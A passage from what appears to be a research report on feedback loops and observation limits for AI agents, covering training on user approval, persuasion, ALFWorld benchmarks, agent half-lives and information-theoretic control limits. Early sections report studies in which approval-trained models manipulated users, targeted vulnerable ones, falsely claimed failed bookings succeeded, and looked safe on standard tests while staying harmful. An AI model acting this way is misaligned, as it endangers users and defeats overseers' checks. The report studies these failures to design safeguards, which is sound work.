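3. The researchers select the conversations with the best and worst ratings.
4. Training makes replies like the best ones more likely and replies like the worst ones less likely.

The model learned to manipulate users in all four settings the researchers built, within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, users wanted support for harmful plans and rewarded the model for giving it. The trained model told a chef recovering from a heroin addiction that a small hit before a critic's visit was a great idea. In the political setting, it agreed with users however extreme their views were. In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something risky, and those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards.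 The model learned to leave out the risks, and encouraged a transplant patient to skip a dose of the medication that prevents organ rejection.

In the booking setting, the model tried to reserve tickets or tables with a tool that always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Once training has taught the model that users rate good news highly, it can tell this lie in a single message without seeing anyone's reaction.

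Before this training, the same model could also read users' messages, and it behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some bad advice. In these settings, rewarding the model for users' approval made it manipulative, while seeing their messages alone had not.

Because the feedback was simulated, these results are limited evidence about real products. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that most real users would not rate replies this way. They argue that a small minority might, and that this would be enough for a model to learn to manipulate. The flattering version of GPT-4o is some evidence that real ratings can have a similar effect, although OpenAI changed several other things at the same time.

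### Finding the users who can be exploited

To test the argument about minorities, Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users exploitable, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. The model could see notes about each user's character, as a chatbot with a memory can. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to find them and give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. In one example, two versions of a user called Mateo write the same message about shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes describe him as independent, the model praises his courage and offers to help him find the cause of his anger. When they describe him as gullible, it tells him that his wife should be more submissive.

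As in the two-item example, withholding information would probably have helped here, because so few users could be exploited. But hiding the notes may not be enough. In further tests, where half the users were exploitable, the model could also learn to recognise them from small differences in their first message, or from their second message when the first did not distinguish them. This was sometimes harder to learn, but users' messages cannot be hidden from a chatbot, which has to read them to do its job.

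Companies also train models on the ratings of paid annotators. Williams and colleagues think that annotators are somewhat safer judges than users, because the model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it. It may still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it cannot target one person's weaknesses. A developer could get some of this benefit by keeping personal details out of any conversation that counts towards the model's reward.

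### Attempts to repair the training

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety data to the training, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so the model looked safer than it was. The version that targeted 2% of users was also hard to detect, because it did no worse than the original model on those tests.

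They then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, check each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and in one version they used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed much of the obviously harmful material, but the model being trained still learned to produce such material from the borderline cases that got through.

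Filtering also led the booking model to stop falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and start talking people out of booking. When its tool failed for a user who wanted a film festival pass but was worried about subtitles, the filtered model did not mention the failure. It used the user's worry as an excuse, agreeing that subtitles could be tiring and suggesting a shorter film first. The filter was much worse at recognising this kind of harm than an outright lie.

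These repairs all left the users' ratings in the reward, so the model could still get a higher reward by influencing people. Each filter only changed which ways of influencing them would work.

### Training as a source of skill

Reactions collected for training can also make an agent better at persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 possible replies and the reward model picked one. This added 2.32 points to the persuasive effect of the Llama models they tested, which had averaged 7.3. A small model that could run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the much larger GPT-4o. The leading commercial models gained less, 0.63 points on an average of 9.8.

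Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. The improvement came from predicting how people would react, based on earlier people's reactions. An agent could use the same kind of prediction to choose among drafts of a single message to someone it will never hear from.

Choosing replies this way also made the Llama models' claims slightly less accurate. The false claims may not have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. But a developer who rewards only changes of opinion is not training the model to be accurate.

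### Which loop to cut

The evidence favours leaving people's reactions out of an agent's reward rather than hiding those reactions from the agent while it works. Hiding them leaves the agent with most of its power to persuade and takes away information it needs for ordinary tasks. Leaving them out of the reward removes an incentive to manipulate that Williams and colleagues could not reliably control by other means, and still lets the agent read and answer replies.

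This conclusion is an inference, because no experiment here trained matching agents with and without each loop. Williams and colleagues compared a model before and after training on approval, but did not test a different reward that would have made it equally useful. A path-specific objective or MONA might provide such a reward, with the limits already described.

Removing some information from the execution loop still looks worthwhile because the agent loses so little by it. A booking assistant, for example, does not need a user's heart rate or notes on how gullible she is. Without such details, an agent would find it harder to single out vulnerable people, even if it had acquired a motive to manipulate from some other source.

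Changing the reward also does not stop a person from instructing a model to persuade. The British participants changed their minds after talking to models that tried to persuade them only because they were instructed to. If a political campaign gave the same instruction, limiting the model to single messages might reduce its immediate effect by about a third, provided the campaign could not compensate by sending more messages.

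## How much competence agents lose without observations

Shah and Millidge expect an agent without feedback to fail once events depart from its plan. The error-growth formula suggests that the timing depends on the environment. Recent experiments show how much competence AI agents lose in practice and why a simple test can greatly understate the loss.

### A household game and a fixed routine

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, studied ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated home, like cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent reads a description of what is in front of it and a list of the actions the game currently allows, such as taking bowl 1 from cabinet 4. It then picks an action and reads the result, for up to 50 steps. Developers often use ALFWorld to show that a new training method works.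 The main test has 134 "unseen" games, set in rooms that did not appear in training.

The game seems to require close observation, because the agent has to find the bowl and remember what it has done with it. Chen and Chen tested this with Patrol, a short script with no language model.

1. Patrol ranks the places in a room by how often they held that kind of object in the training games.
2. It visits them in that order, opens any that are closed, and checks whether the object is there.
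3. When it finds the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean and place, without checking whether each action worked.

Patrol solved all 134 unseen games in an average of 9.7 steps. ALFWorld's own expert program, which can read hidden information about the game's state, solved 90.3%. Chen and Chen conclude that an agent can solve ALFWorld open loop. This conclusion is slightly too strong because Patrol looks for the object at each stop, though it needs no other observation. In ALFWorld, bowls turn up in much the same places in every home, and actions always work.

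An agent with almost no feedback looks fully competent in a world this predictable. The clinic's reminder agent could send messages on a fixed schedule for months before anyone noticed that it cannot tell when the mail server is down.

### Information that leaks back

Chen and Chen then tested six small language models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Other researchers had trained four of them on ALFWorld by reinforcement learning. In the "blind" test, Chen and Chen made every observation blank. The strongest model, with 7 billion parameters, solved 91.8% of unseen games under normal conditions and 74.6% blind.

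However, the model still had the list of allowed actions. The list includes taking the bowl from cabinet 4 only when the bowl is there, so it reveals what the empty observation was meant to hide. A version of Patrol that read only the list also solved every unseen game. In the "decoy" test, Chen and Chen added false entries so that the list included taking the wanted object from every place. The list-reading version's success rate fell to 18.7%, while the original Patrol still solved every game.

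The table shows the percentage of unseen games that each of the four trained models solved. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are the reinforcement learning methods used to train the models.

| Model | Normal | Blind | Decoy | Blind and decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, PPO | 50.7 | 25.4 | 42.5 | 9.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 60.5 | 18.7 | 49.3 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GiGPO | 79.1 | 52.2 | 61.2 | 25.4 |
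| 7 billion parameters, GiGPO | 91.8 | 74.6 | 83.6 | 23.9 |

The strongest model lost 17 points when it could not read the observations, but 68 points when the list was unreliable too. A developer who ran only the blind test would have concluded that the model hardly needed observations. Even 23.9% may overstate what it could do with no information, because the decoys hide only the object's location. When Chen and Chen removed the list, no model solved a single game, partly because the list also supplies the exact names the game accepts. For instance, the strongest model tried to go to "coffee table 1" when the game only recognises "coffeetable 1".

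A leak like this could also defeat an attempt to prevent manipulation. For example, the clinic's agent cannot read patients' replies, but it can tell from the calendar which wording worked.

Chen and Chen's method for detecting such dependence would be useful here. They took 1,376 moments from games that the expert program had solved, and changed the observation, the list or both in a way that changed which action was correct. They then measured the model's responsiveness,

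$$R = \pi(A \mid \text{edited input}) - \pi(A \mid \text{original input}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model chooses $A$, the action that the edit makes correct. (If the edit makes $A$ wrong, the sign is reversed.) A model that follows the edit completely scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. The strongest model scored 0.50 for changes to the observation and 0.25 for changes to the list. The smaller model trained by the same method scored 0.24 and 0.44, so it relied more on the list. The clinic could run a similar test by changing what patients had supposedly replied, leaving everything else that their replies affect to change with them, and checking whether the agent's next message changed.

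### One check on each result

In the "slip" test, every attempt to handle an object had a 30% chance of failing. A failed attempt changed nothing, and the game printed "Nothing happens." Patrol, which does not read these messages, saw its success rate fall from 100% to 33.6%. Cleaning a bowl and putting it away takes three such actions, and the chance that all three work is 0.7³, or about 34% (author's own calculation). Patrol solved only 17.6% of tasks with two objects, which take more actions.

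Chen and Chen then added one rule, which was to repeat an action if the reply is "Nothing happens." Patrol again solved every unseen game and needed only 1.7 more steps on average. It had been failing because it did not observe whether its own actions had worked.

This is encouraging for developers who want to withhold people's reactions from an agent. The clinic's agent could make the equivalent check by finding out whether a message bounced, without learning how patients felt about it. Such a check may restore most of an agent's competence while giving it little help with manipulation, but this depends on the task. If the agent's job is to comfort patients, it needs to see their reactions to check whether it succeeded.

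The language models received the same replies as Patrol but barely reacted to them. When Chen and Chen replaced the report of a successful action with "Nothing happens.", the strongest model's responsiveness was 0.03. During the slip test, it repeated a failed action immediately in only 13 of 403 cases. It still solved 87.3% of the games because it discovered the failure later, when the next action it needed was not allowed, but this took an extra 7.4 steps per game. An agent may not use the feedback it gets, so comparing agents with and without an observation may show only how little they have learned to do with it.

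The "hint" test showed that the models also relied heavily on the information they were given. The strongest model solved 99.3% of the games when the task included the object's true location. When the location was false, the model went there first every time and solved only 64.9%, even though its observations showed that the object was missing.

All of these results come from one benchmark and from small models that were well behind the best systems of 2026. Each model played each game once. None had trained on games with empty observations, false list entries or failing actions, so some of their failures may be due to unfamiliarity. A model trained with unreliable actions might learn to retry them, and one trained without observations might search more systematically. Chen and Chen suggest training a model on the altered games to test whether unfamiliarity explains the failures. They also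 note that Patrol benefits from ALFWorld's regular rooms and would do worse where objects are harder to predict.

### Fixed plans and replanning in stronger agents

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested larger and newer open models on ALFWorld and other benchmarks. In one condition, the agent wrote a complete plan at the start and followed it. In another, it checked the result of each step and revised the rest of the plan if necessary. In SWE-bench Verified, agents must fix faults in real software, and in WebArena they must carry out tasks on websites. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

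| Model | ALFWorld, fixed | ALFWorld, revised | SWE-bench, fixed | SWE-bench, revised | WebArena, fixed | WebArena, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 55.6 | 63.3 | 37.2 | 39.5 | 37.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.0 | 66.2 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 36.4 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 51.5 | 55.0 | 24.7 | 17.0 | 29.0 | 36.4 |

Revising the plan helped every model in the household game, by 3.5 to 11.2 points. It made two of the three models worse at repairing software and one worse at website tasks. So replanning does not reliably help, at least in the simple form that Oota and colleagues tested.

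These comparisons probably understate how much competence agents lose without observations, because an agent can follow a fixed plan and still observe the results of its actions. In Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues' *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), for example, the model carrying out a fixed plan saw the current web page before every action. The experiment used 158 WebArena tasks that five models without explicit planning had failed in all 25 attempts.

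In tests by Zambrano and colleagues, agents with fixed plans were more consistent than agents that made a new plan at every step, but not more successful overall. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents with fixed plans repeated a success on a task they had solved once 53% of the time, against 39% for replanning agents. But replanning agents solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once, against 5.7% with fixed plans. Multiplying the two figures gives overall success rates of 3.7% for replanning and 3.0% for fixed plans (author's own calculation). With the other two models, replanning did as well or slightly better when both methods wrote their plans as ordinary lists of steps.

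Replanning made a much larger difference to a simulated robot arm in Naouali, Wu and colleagues' *VLCP* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the program that controlled the arm. The arm completed 2 of 57 tasks when the model wrote the program once, at the start, and 20 when the model received new camera images every 50 steps and rewrote the program. In a larger set of runs with rewriting, the arm later lifted the object after 27.3% of failed grasps.

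The program written once still received the positions of the arm and the objects at every step, but it could not change its method of gripping if that method was wrong. GPT-5.5 also had about ten chances to write a good program in one condition and only one in the other, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts rather than the images.

*AEROS* (2026), which describes a system for controlling robots, reports a result very similar to the slip test. Part of the robot's task was an alignment that failed 30% of the time. The robot succeeded in 70 of 100 trials when it followed a fixed plan, and in all 100 when it planned again after each step, which took only 0.7 more steps on average.

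### When the robot can afford not to look

Robots can also do better by looking less often, if little changes in the meantime. *REACT* (2026) compares how often a robot should look when its model plans a sequence of movements from camera images. On ordinary tasks such as stacking bowls and unscrewing bottle caps, the robot succeeded 58.7% of the time when it carried out 50 movements before looking again, and 35.9% of the time when it looked after every 10. Each new plan could pick a different way of doing the task, so the robot sometimes switched methods partway through and got stuck.

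Pouring rice up to a given level reversed the result. The robot succeeded in 33% of attempts when it looked after every 10 movements, but in 3% when it looked after every 50, because it reacted too late to the rising rice and poured too much. A developer who tested only the bowls would have chosen the setting that nearly always failed with rice.

REACT introduces a system that keeps one long plan and adjusts it gradually as new images arrive. It succeeded in 64.8% of the ordinary attempts and 63% of the rice attempts. This suggests that frequent looking caused trouble mostly because it meant starting a new plan each time, and that the new information itself was useful.

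*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes that robots often do best when they observe at intermediate intervals, but that this is mostly limited to robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. Robots that learn by reinforcement or plan with an explicit model usually do best when they plan as often as possible.

### Whether an agent's success has a half-life

If an agent cannot repair its mistakes, its chance of success should fall steadily as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord looked for this pattern in data from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. METR had measured how often various agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software, and how long each task took a person. As Ord (2025) showed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a very simple rule fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve. The rule gives each agent the same chance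 of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h},$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

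The rule also predicts that tasks an agent can do with 80% reliability are about a third as long as those it can do with 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, METR estimated these lengths at 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this close enough, given how noisy the data were.

Ord took the pattern as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing any part fails the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from mistakes. Patrol fails this way in the slip test. But a constant failure rate does not show that an agent never recovers, because an agent that repaired nine out of ten of its mistakes would still have a half-life, about ten times as long as if it repaired none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives more direct evidence from METR's own reading of failed attempts. It reports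 that newer models had become much better at adapting to mistakes, but that agents still seemed to struggle in environments without clear feedback loops.

People's success rate fell more slowly with task length than it would with a constant half-life. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20% (the 0.4% is this report's calculation; Ord's essay gives 6.25%, an arithmetical slip). Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but also that averaging over people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

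### What newer data show

Ord gave up the constant failure rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ describes how the failure rate changes. If $k$ is 1, the rate is constant and the agent has a half-life. If $k$ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. The estimate was about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Compared with the half-life rule, agents therefore do better on tasks longer than their 50% length and worse on shorter ones.

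High reliability is very hard to estimate from such data. METR's curve fits slightly better than the one Ord now prefers, but its estimate of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time is about twenty times longer. That difference matters a lot when deciding how long an agent can work before somebody checks its results.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the falling failure rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half of its tasks and 100 minutes on the rest. It completes 56% of 20-minute tasks. If it had a single half-life, it would complete 31% of 40-minute tasks. It completes 41%, nearly all of them from the easier half, so its failure rate seems to fall (author's own calculation).

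Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed twice at a 10-minute task as once at an equally difficult 20-minute task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate rises during a task, the second half of the long task is riskier, so two successes on the short task should be more likely than one on the long one. Zhao applied this reasoning to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the rate falls within a task. For several of the strongest models, including all five in the older of METR's two datasets, the results suggested a rising rate.

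This conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is no harder than a short task. Zhao tested the assumption with chains of simple arithmetic and found that it did not hold. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. The success rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by even more, 31.5 percentage points, when the task continued to 96. The longer lists of numbers in the instructions accounted for the largest part of the effect in both models. METR's agents might therefore do badly on long tasks because those tasks are harder from the beginning, and not because errors accumulate.

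The half-life rule is still a convenient approximation, but a single half-life does not fit the newer data well. To find out whether agents really become more or less likely to fail as they work, Zhao recommends that benchmarks record whether each attempt is still correct at fixed points during the task, not only whether it succeeds at the end.

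## How much a few observations buy

In ALFWorld, one yes-or-no check after each action restored a fixed routine to a perfect score. Developers might therefore ration an agent's observations, so that it sees enough to do its job but too little to do much harm. Rationing would be easy if every bit of information added the same small amount to an agent's power. Mathematicians and engineers have proved limits on what an agent can do with a given number of bits, but these limits are much too loose for a safety rule.

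### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. A random string of five binary digits has 32 equally likely values and an entropy of 5 bits. If the value is certain, the entropy is 0.

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you about another. If $X$ is the state of the environment and $A$ is the agent's action, it is

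$$I(X;A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A),$$

where $H(X \mid A)$ is the average uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Suppose an agent copies the first two digits of a random five-digit string into its action. Anyone who sees the action then knows those two digits, so the mutual information is 2 bits.

The mutual information between the current state and the agent's actions is 0 for a blind policy, which uses no information about the state, and positive for a sighted policy, which uses some. This measure counts only information that affects what the agent does. If an agent ignores a report, as the language models in ALFWorld mostly ignored "Nothing happens.", the report does not increase the mutual information.

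### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

Suppose the environment starts in state $X$, the agent takes action $A$, and the environment ends in state $Y$. The agent has reduced the entropy by $\Delta H = H(X) - H(Y)$, which measures how much more predictable the environment has become. As Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000),

$$\Delta H \le \Delta H_{\text{blind}} + I(X;A).$$

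The term $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest reduction any blind policy could achieve from its most favorable starting distribution of states. Earplugs, for example, make things quieter whatever the noise is, so their effect belongs to this term. Noise-cancelling headphones need information about the incoming sound because they measure it and play its inverse. The second term limits how much that information can help.

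In the simplest case, a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the agent can flip it or leave it alone. A blind agent can't reduce the switch's entropy, because the switch is just as unpredictable after a flip. An agent that sees the switch can flip it only when it is on, so it always ends up off, and 1 bit of information removes 1 bit of entropy. If the agent's sensor is wrong one time in ten, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the agent can remove the same amount of entropy (author's own calculation).

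In a later paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd prove the theorem by treating a sighted agent as a collection of blind ones.

1. Take all the occasions on which the sighted agent chooses some action $a$. On those occasions, it does exactly what a blind agent that always chooses $a$ would do. The only difference is that the starting states are the ones that led it to choose $a$.
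2. No blind agent can reduce entropy by more than $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$, so $H(Y \mid A=a) \ge H(X \mid A=a) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$.
3. Averaging over the agent's actions gives $H(Y \mid A) \ge H(X \mid A) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$.
4. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the outcome as someone who does, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A)$. Therefore $H(Y) \ge H(X \mid A) - \Delta H_{\text{blind}}$, and subtracting both sides from $H(X)$ gives the theorem.

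### A guessing game

*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, applies it to a game. A computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-digit binary strings at random, and the agent enters a string of its own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The agent tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

A blind agent can do no better than always enter the same string, such as 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, and each of the other 30 possible outputs occurs in one case. The entropy is

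$$\tfrac{2}{32}\times 4 + \tfrac{30}{32}\times 5 \approx 4.94 \text{ bits},$$

barely less than the original 5. An agent that sees some of the digits can copy them and guess 1 for the rest. The table shows how much entropy remains (author's own calculation).

| Digits seen | Entropy left, in bits | Removed by seeing the last of these digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.21 |
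| 3 | 4.11 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.83 |

The first two digits together remove 0.3 bits of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.83. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback "essentially a zero sum game", in which each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. That limit applies to the total, so a single additional bit can remove more than one bit of entropy. In the five-digit game, a blind agent can remove at most 1 bit ($\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$), which it does if the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111. The theorem therefore allows an agent that sees four digits to remove up to 5 bits, but it removes only 2.17. This leaves room for the fifth digit to remove 2.83 bits without exceeding the limit on the total.

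Which information the agent gets also matters. Suppose it can recognise 22 of the strings other than 00000 but cannot tell the remaining ten apart. Its actions then carry 3.96 bits of information, slightly less than if it saw four digits. Yet it leaves less entropy (1.56 bits instead of 2.83) because it matches the string far more often (author's own calculation).

*Proof Explained* also describes a harsher game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the agent knows that the computer has picked one of two strings, and one more bit of information would identify which. Without that bit, the agent guesses wrong half the time, and the output has an entropy of 3.48 bits. With it, the agent always matches the string, so one bit of information reduces the entropy by 3.48 bits, to 0 (author's own calculation).

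The theorem still holds, because its blind term doesn't refer to the agent's actual situation. A blind agent that started with a known string would always match it, so $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is 0, and the sighted agent has used 1 bit to remove the 1 bit of uncertainty it started with. But the theorem doesn't limit how much worse an agent would do in its actual situation without some observation, which is what a developer would want to know.

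The theorem is more useful for working out how much an agent must have observed. If an agent in the first game reduces the entropy by 2.17 bits, from 5 to 2.83, it must have used at least 1.17 bits of information. It actually used 4. An observer can get a closer estimate by changing the starting conditions. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same agent reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, which shows that it used at least 3 bits of information.

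### When one bit doubles an agent's power

The alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that observing $N$ more bits lets an agent do at most $N$ more bits of optimisation. His conjecture resembles the theorem, but it measures optimisation differently, by how well an agent can bring about whatever outcome someone asks for. The agent receives a randomly chosen goal $G$ and acts, which leads to an outcome $Y$. Its optimisation is $I(G;Y)$, the number of bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. An agent that can reliably produce any of 1,024 outcomes on request scores 10 bits, while one that always produces the same outcome scores zero.

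The switch fits the conjecture. An agent that sees the switch can turn it on or off as requested, so 1 bit of observation raises its score from 0 to 1. But Wentworth found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. In it, a channel can carry a million-bit message only if the agent also enters the right password, which is 50 random bits long. Otherwise the channel outputs 0. An agent that can't see the password has a 1 in $2^{50}$ chance of guessing right, so it scores about a billionth of a bit. Seeing the password raises its score to a million bits.

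The same thing happens with a password of one binary digit. A blind agent guesses it correctly half the time and scores about 500,000 bits. Seeing the digit doubles its score to a million (author's own calculation). Each extra digit halves a blind agent's power, so observing 50 bits can multiply that power by $2^{50}$, whereas under the conjecture it could add at most 50.

This is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd, because entropy measures how predictable the outcome is, while Wentworth's score measures how much choice the agent has over it. If a blind agent at the password channel always sends a message of zeros, the output is 0 whether or not it guesses the password. The system's uncertainty falls from 50 bits to none. Seeing the password could not reduce the entropy any further, but by Wentworth's measure the blind agent has no power.

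Wentworth's measure is closer to people's fear that a capable agent could bring about whatever it wants. One reader objected that his example was artificial, since knowing a short formula doesn't give anyone control over the whole world. Wentworth replied that a few bits often do have large effects, citing knowledge of which catalyst to use in the Haber process, which people use to make fertiliser and explosives. The reader answered that this is knowledge of how the world works, not of its current state.

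The reader's distinction is important, but it makes withholding observations look like a weaker safeguard, because the agent keeps what it learned in training about how the world works. $I(X;A)$ does not count this knowledge, which can be large. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy for an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions carries exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits of information about how the environment responds to actions, if every possible set of responses was equally likely beforehand. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, that is 2,000 bits (this report's calculation).

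As with the password, a little information can make a large difference in dealings with people. A fraudulent message about a delayed parcel is much more convincing to someone who is expecting a parcel, and whether they are expecting one is a single bit of information.

### Steering towards a goal

Entropy is a poor measure of success for most tasks, because an agent that fails every time is perfectly predictable. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that other purposes call for other measures, such as how far the results are from a target distribution. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended the theorem to a broad class of cost functions. *Proof Explained* lists a version for expected scores as a question for further research. The most direct such version is useless, because the blind agent in the comparison may choose its starting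 state. At the password channel, it would choose the state in which its guess is right, and no sighted agent could beat it.

In 2026, a research fellow at Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, proved a version for agents that steer towards a goal. The goal is a distribution of outcomes, and the agent's loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the actual distribution is from the goal. The loss is 0 when the two match. The theorem compares the agent with the best policy that uses only some limited information $Z$. If that policy has a loss of $L^*_Z$ and the agent reaches its goal exactly, then

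$$I(X;A \mid Z) \ge L^*_Z.$$

The left-hand side is the information that the agent's actions carry about the environment beyond what is in $Z$. If the agent falls short of its goal, the theorem subtracts its remaining loss and a correction term from the right-hand side.

The post illustrates this with an umbrella. An agent has to go out to complete a task, and succeeds only if it has an umbrella when it rains and no umbrella when it doesn't. The chance of rain is 50%. With no information about the weather, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which gives a loss of 1 bit. An agent that is always suitably equipped must therefore have at least 1 bit of information about the weather. One that is suitably equipped 99% of the time must have at least 0.92 bits (author's own calculation).

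The older Touchette–Lloyd theorem does not show that the agent that succeeds 99% of the time has any information about the weather, because that agent removes less entropy than a blind agent can. It removes only 0.92 bits, while a blind agent that always stays at home is certain to fail and so removes the full bit.

The new theorem could help developers find information leaks. Suppose the clinic lets its reminder agent see the calendar but not patients' replies. If the agent fills more slots than any policy could using the calendar alone, it must be getting information from somewhere else. That maximum is hard to calculate. The Dovetail post gives a method, but the clinic would first need to know how patients respond to each message.

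### How often an agent needs to look

*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) presents the Touchette–Lloyd theorem as a limit on a single action. Developers can limit either how often a long-running agent observes or how much it learns from each observation.

An agent may lose little accuracy by looking less often. In the environment where errors grow by a tenth at each step ($a = 1.1$), an agent that never looks is typically wrong by about 30,000σ after 100 steps, where σ is the size of a typical disturbance. If it instead sees its exact error at regular intervals and cancels it, only the effects of disturbances since the last look remain. Its typical error just before each correction is then about 2.8σ if it looks every 5 steps and about 5.2σ if it looks every 10 (author's own calculation). With ten looks in 100 steps, the typical error at the end is therefore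 more than 5,000 times smaller than with none.

When errors double at each step ($a = 2$) and the agent observes only every 10 steps, its typical error can reach about 590σ (author's own calculation). The same limit on observation may therefore disable an agent in one task and hardly affect it in another.

### How many bits each look must provide

Each of those looks revealed the exact error. Now suppose that the agent knows only that its error lies somewhere in a range of width $L$, and that each disturbance has a size of at most $W$. An observation of $R$ bits tells it which of $2^R$ equal parts of the range contains the error, so the width falls to $L/2^R$. During the next step, the environment multiplies this width by $a$, and the new disturbance adds $2W$. The range will grow without limit unless the observations shrink it faster than the environment stretches it, which requires

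$$\frac{a}{2^R} < 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad R > \log_2 a.$$

This is the data-rate theorem. *Control Capacity* (2017) explains that a rate above $\log_2 |a|$ bits per step is necessary and sufficient to stabilise such a system. The threshold is 0.14 bits per step when $a$ is 1.1 and 1 bit when $a$ is 2. The paper pictures the error as a stack of binary digits. When $a$ is 2, every digit moves up one place at each step, so a digit that was too small to matter starts to matter. To stop the stack from growing, the agent has to learn and cancel one digit per step.

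These are very small amounts of information. When $a$ is 1.1, one bit per step, showing only which side of its target the agent is on, keeps the error within 2.2$W$. Seeing the exact error would keep it within $W$, while an opponent could push a blind agent 1,164$W$ off target in 50 steps. The first bit therefore gives almost all the benefit of seeing the exact error, unlike the first digit in the guessing game, which gave almost none. One bit every seven steps still keeps the error within about 370$W$. With one bit every eight steps, the error can grow without limit (author's own calculation).

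When several quantities are unstable, the agent needs the sum of their minimum data rates, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains. Quantities whose errors shrink by themselves add nothing to the total. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends the analysis to controllers that don't know the system's exact behaviour, as is usual for an agent that deals with people.

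Touchette and Lloyd found a similar minimum for the logistic map, a short equation that can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny differences soon become large. In one of their simulations, small differences grew by about 50% per step on average. Their theorem implies that a controller cannot hold this system within a range narrower than about 1.5 times the precision of its sensor (author's calculation). The simulated controller came close to this limit.

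The minimum is a long-run average rate. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) shows that a controller that has received more bits than it needed can manage with fewer later. Capping the size of each report may therefore achieve little if the agent can ask for reports more often. On a noisy channel, meeting the minimum average rate may not be enough. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that each unstable part of the system needs its own reliable stream of messages, so an agent that receives many reports can still fail to stabilize the system if those reports are unreliable.

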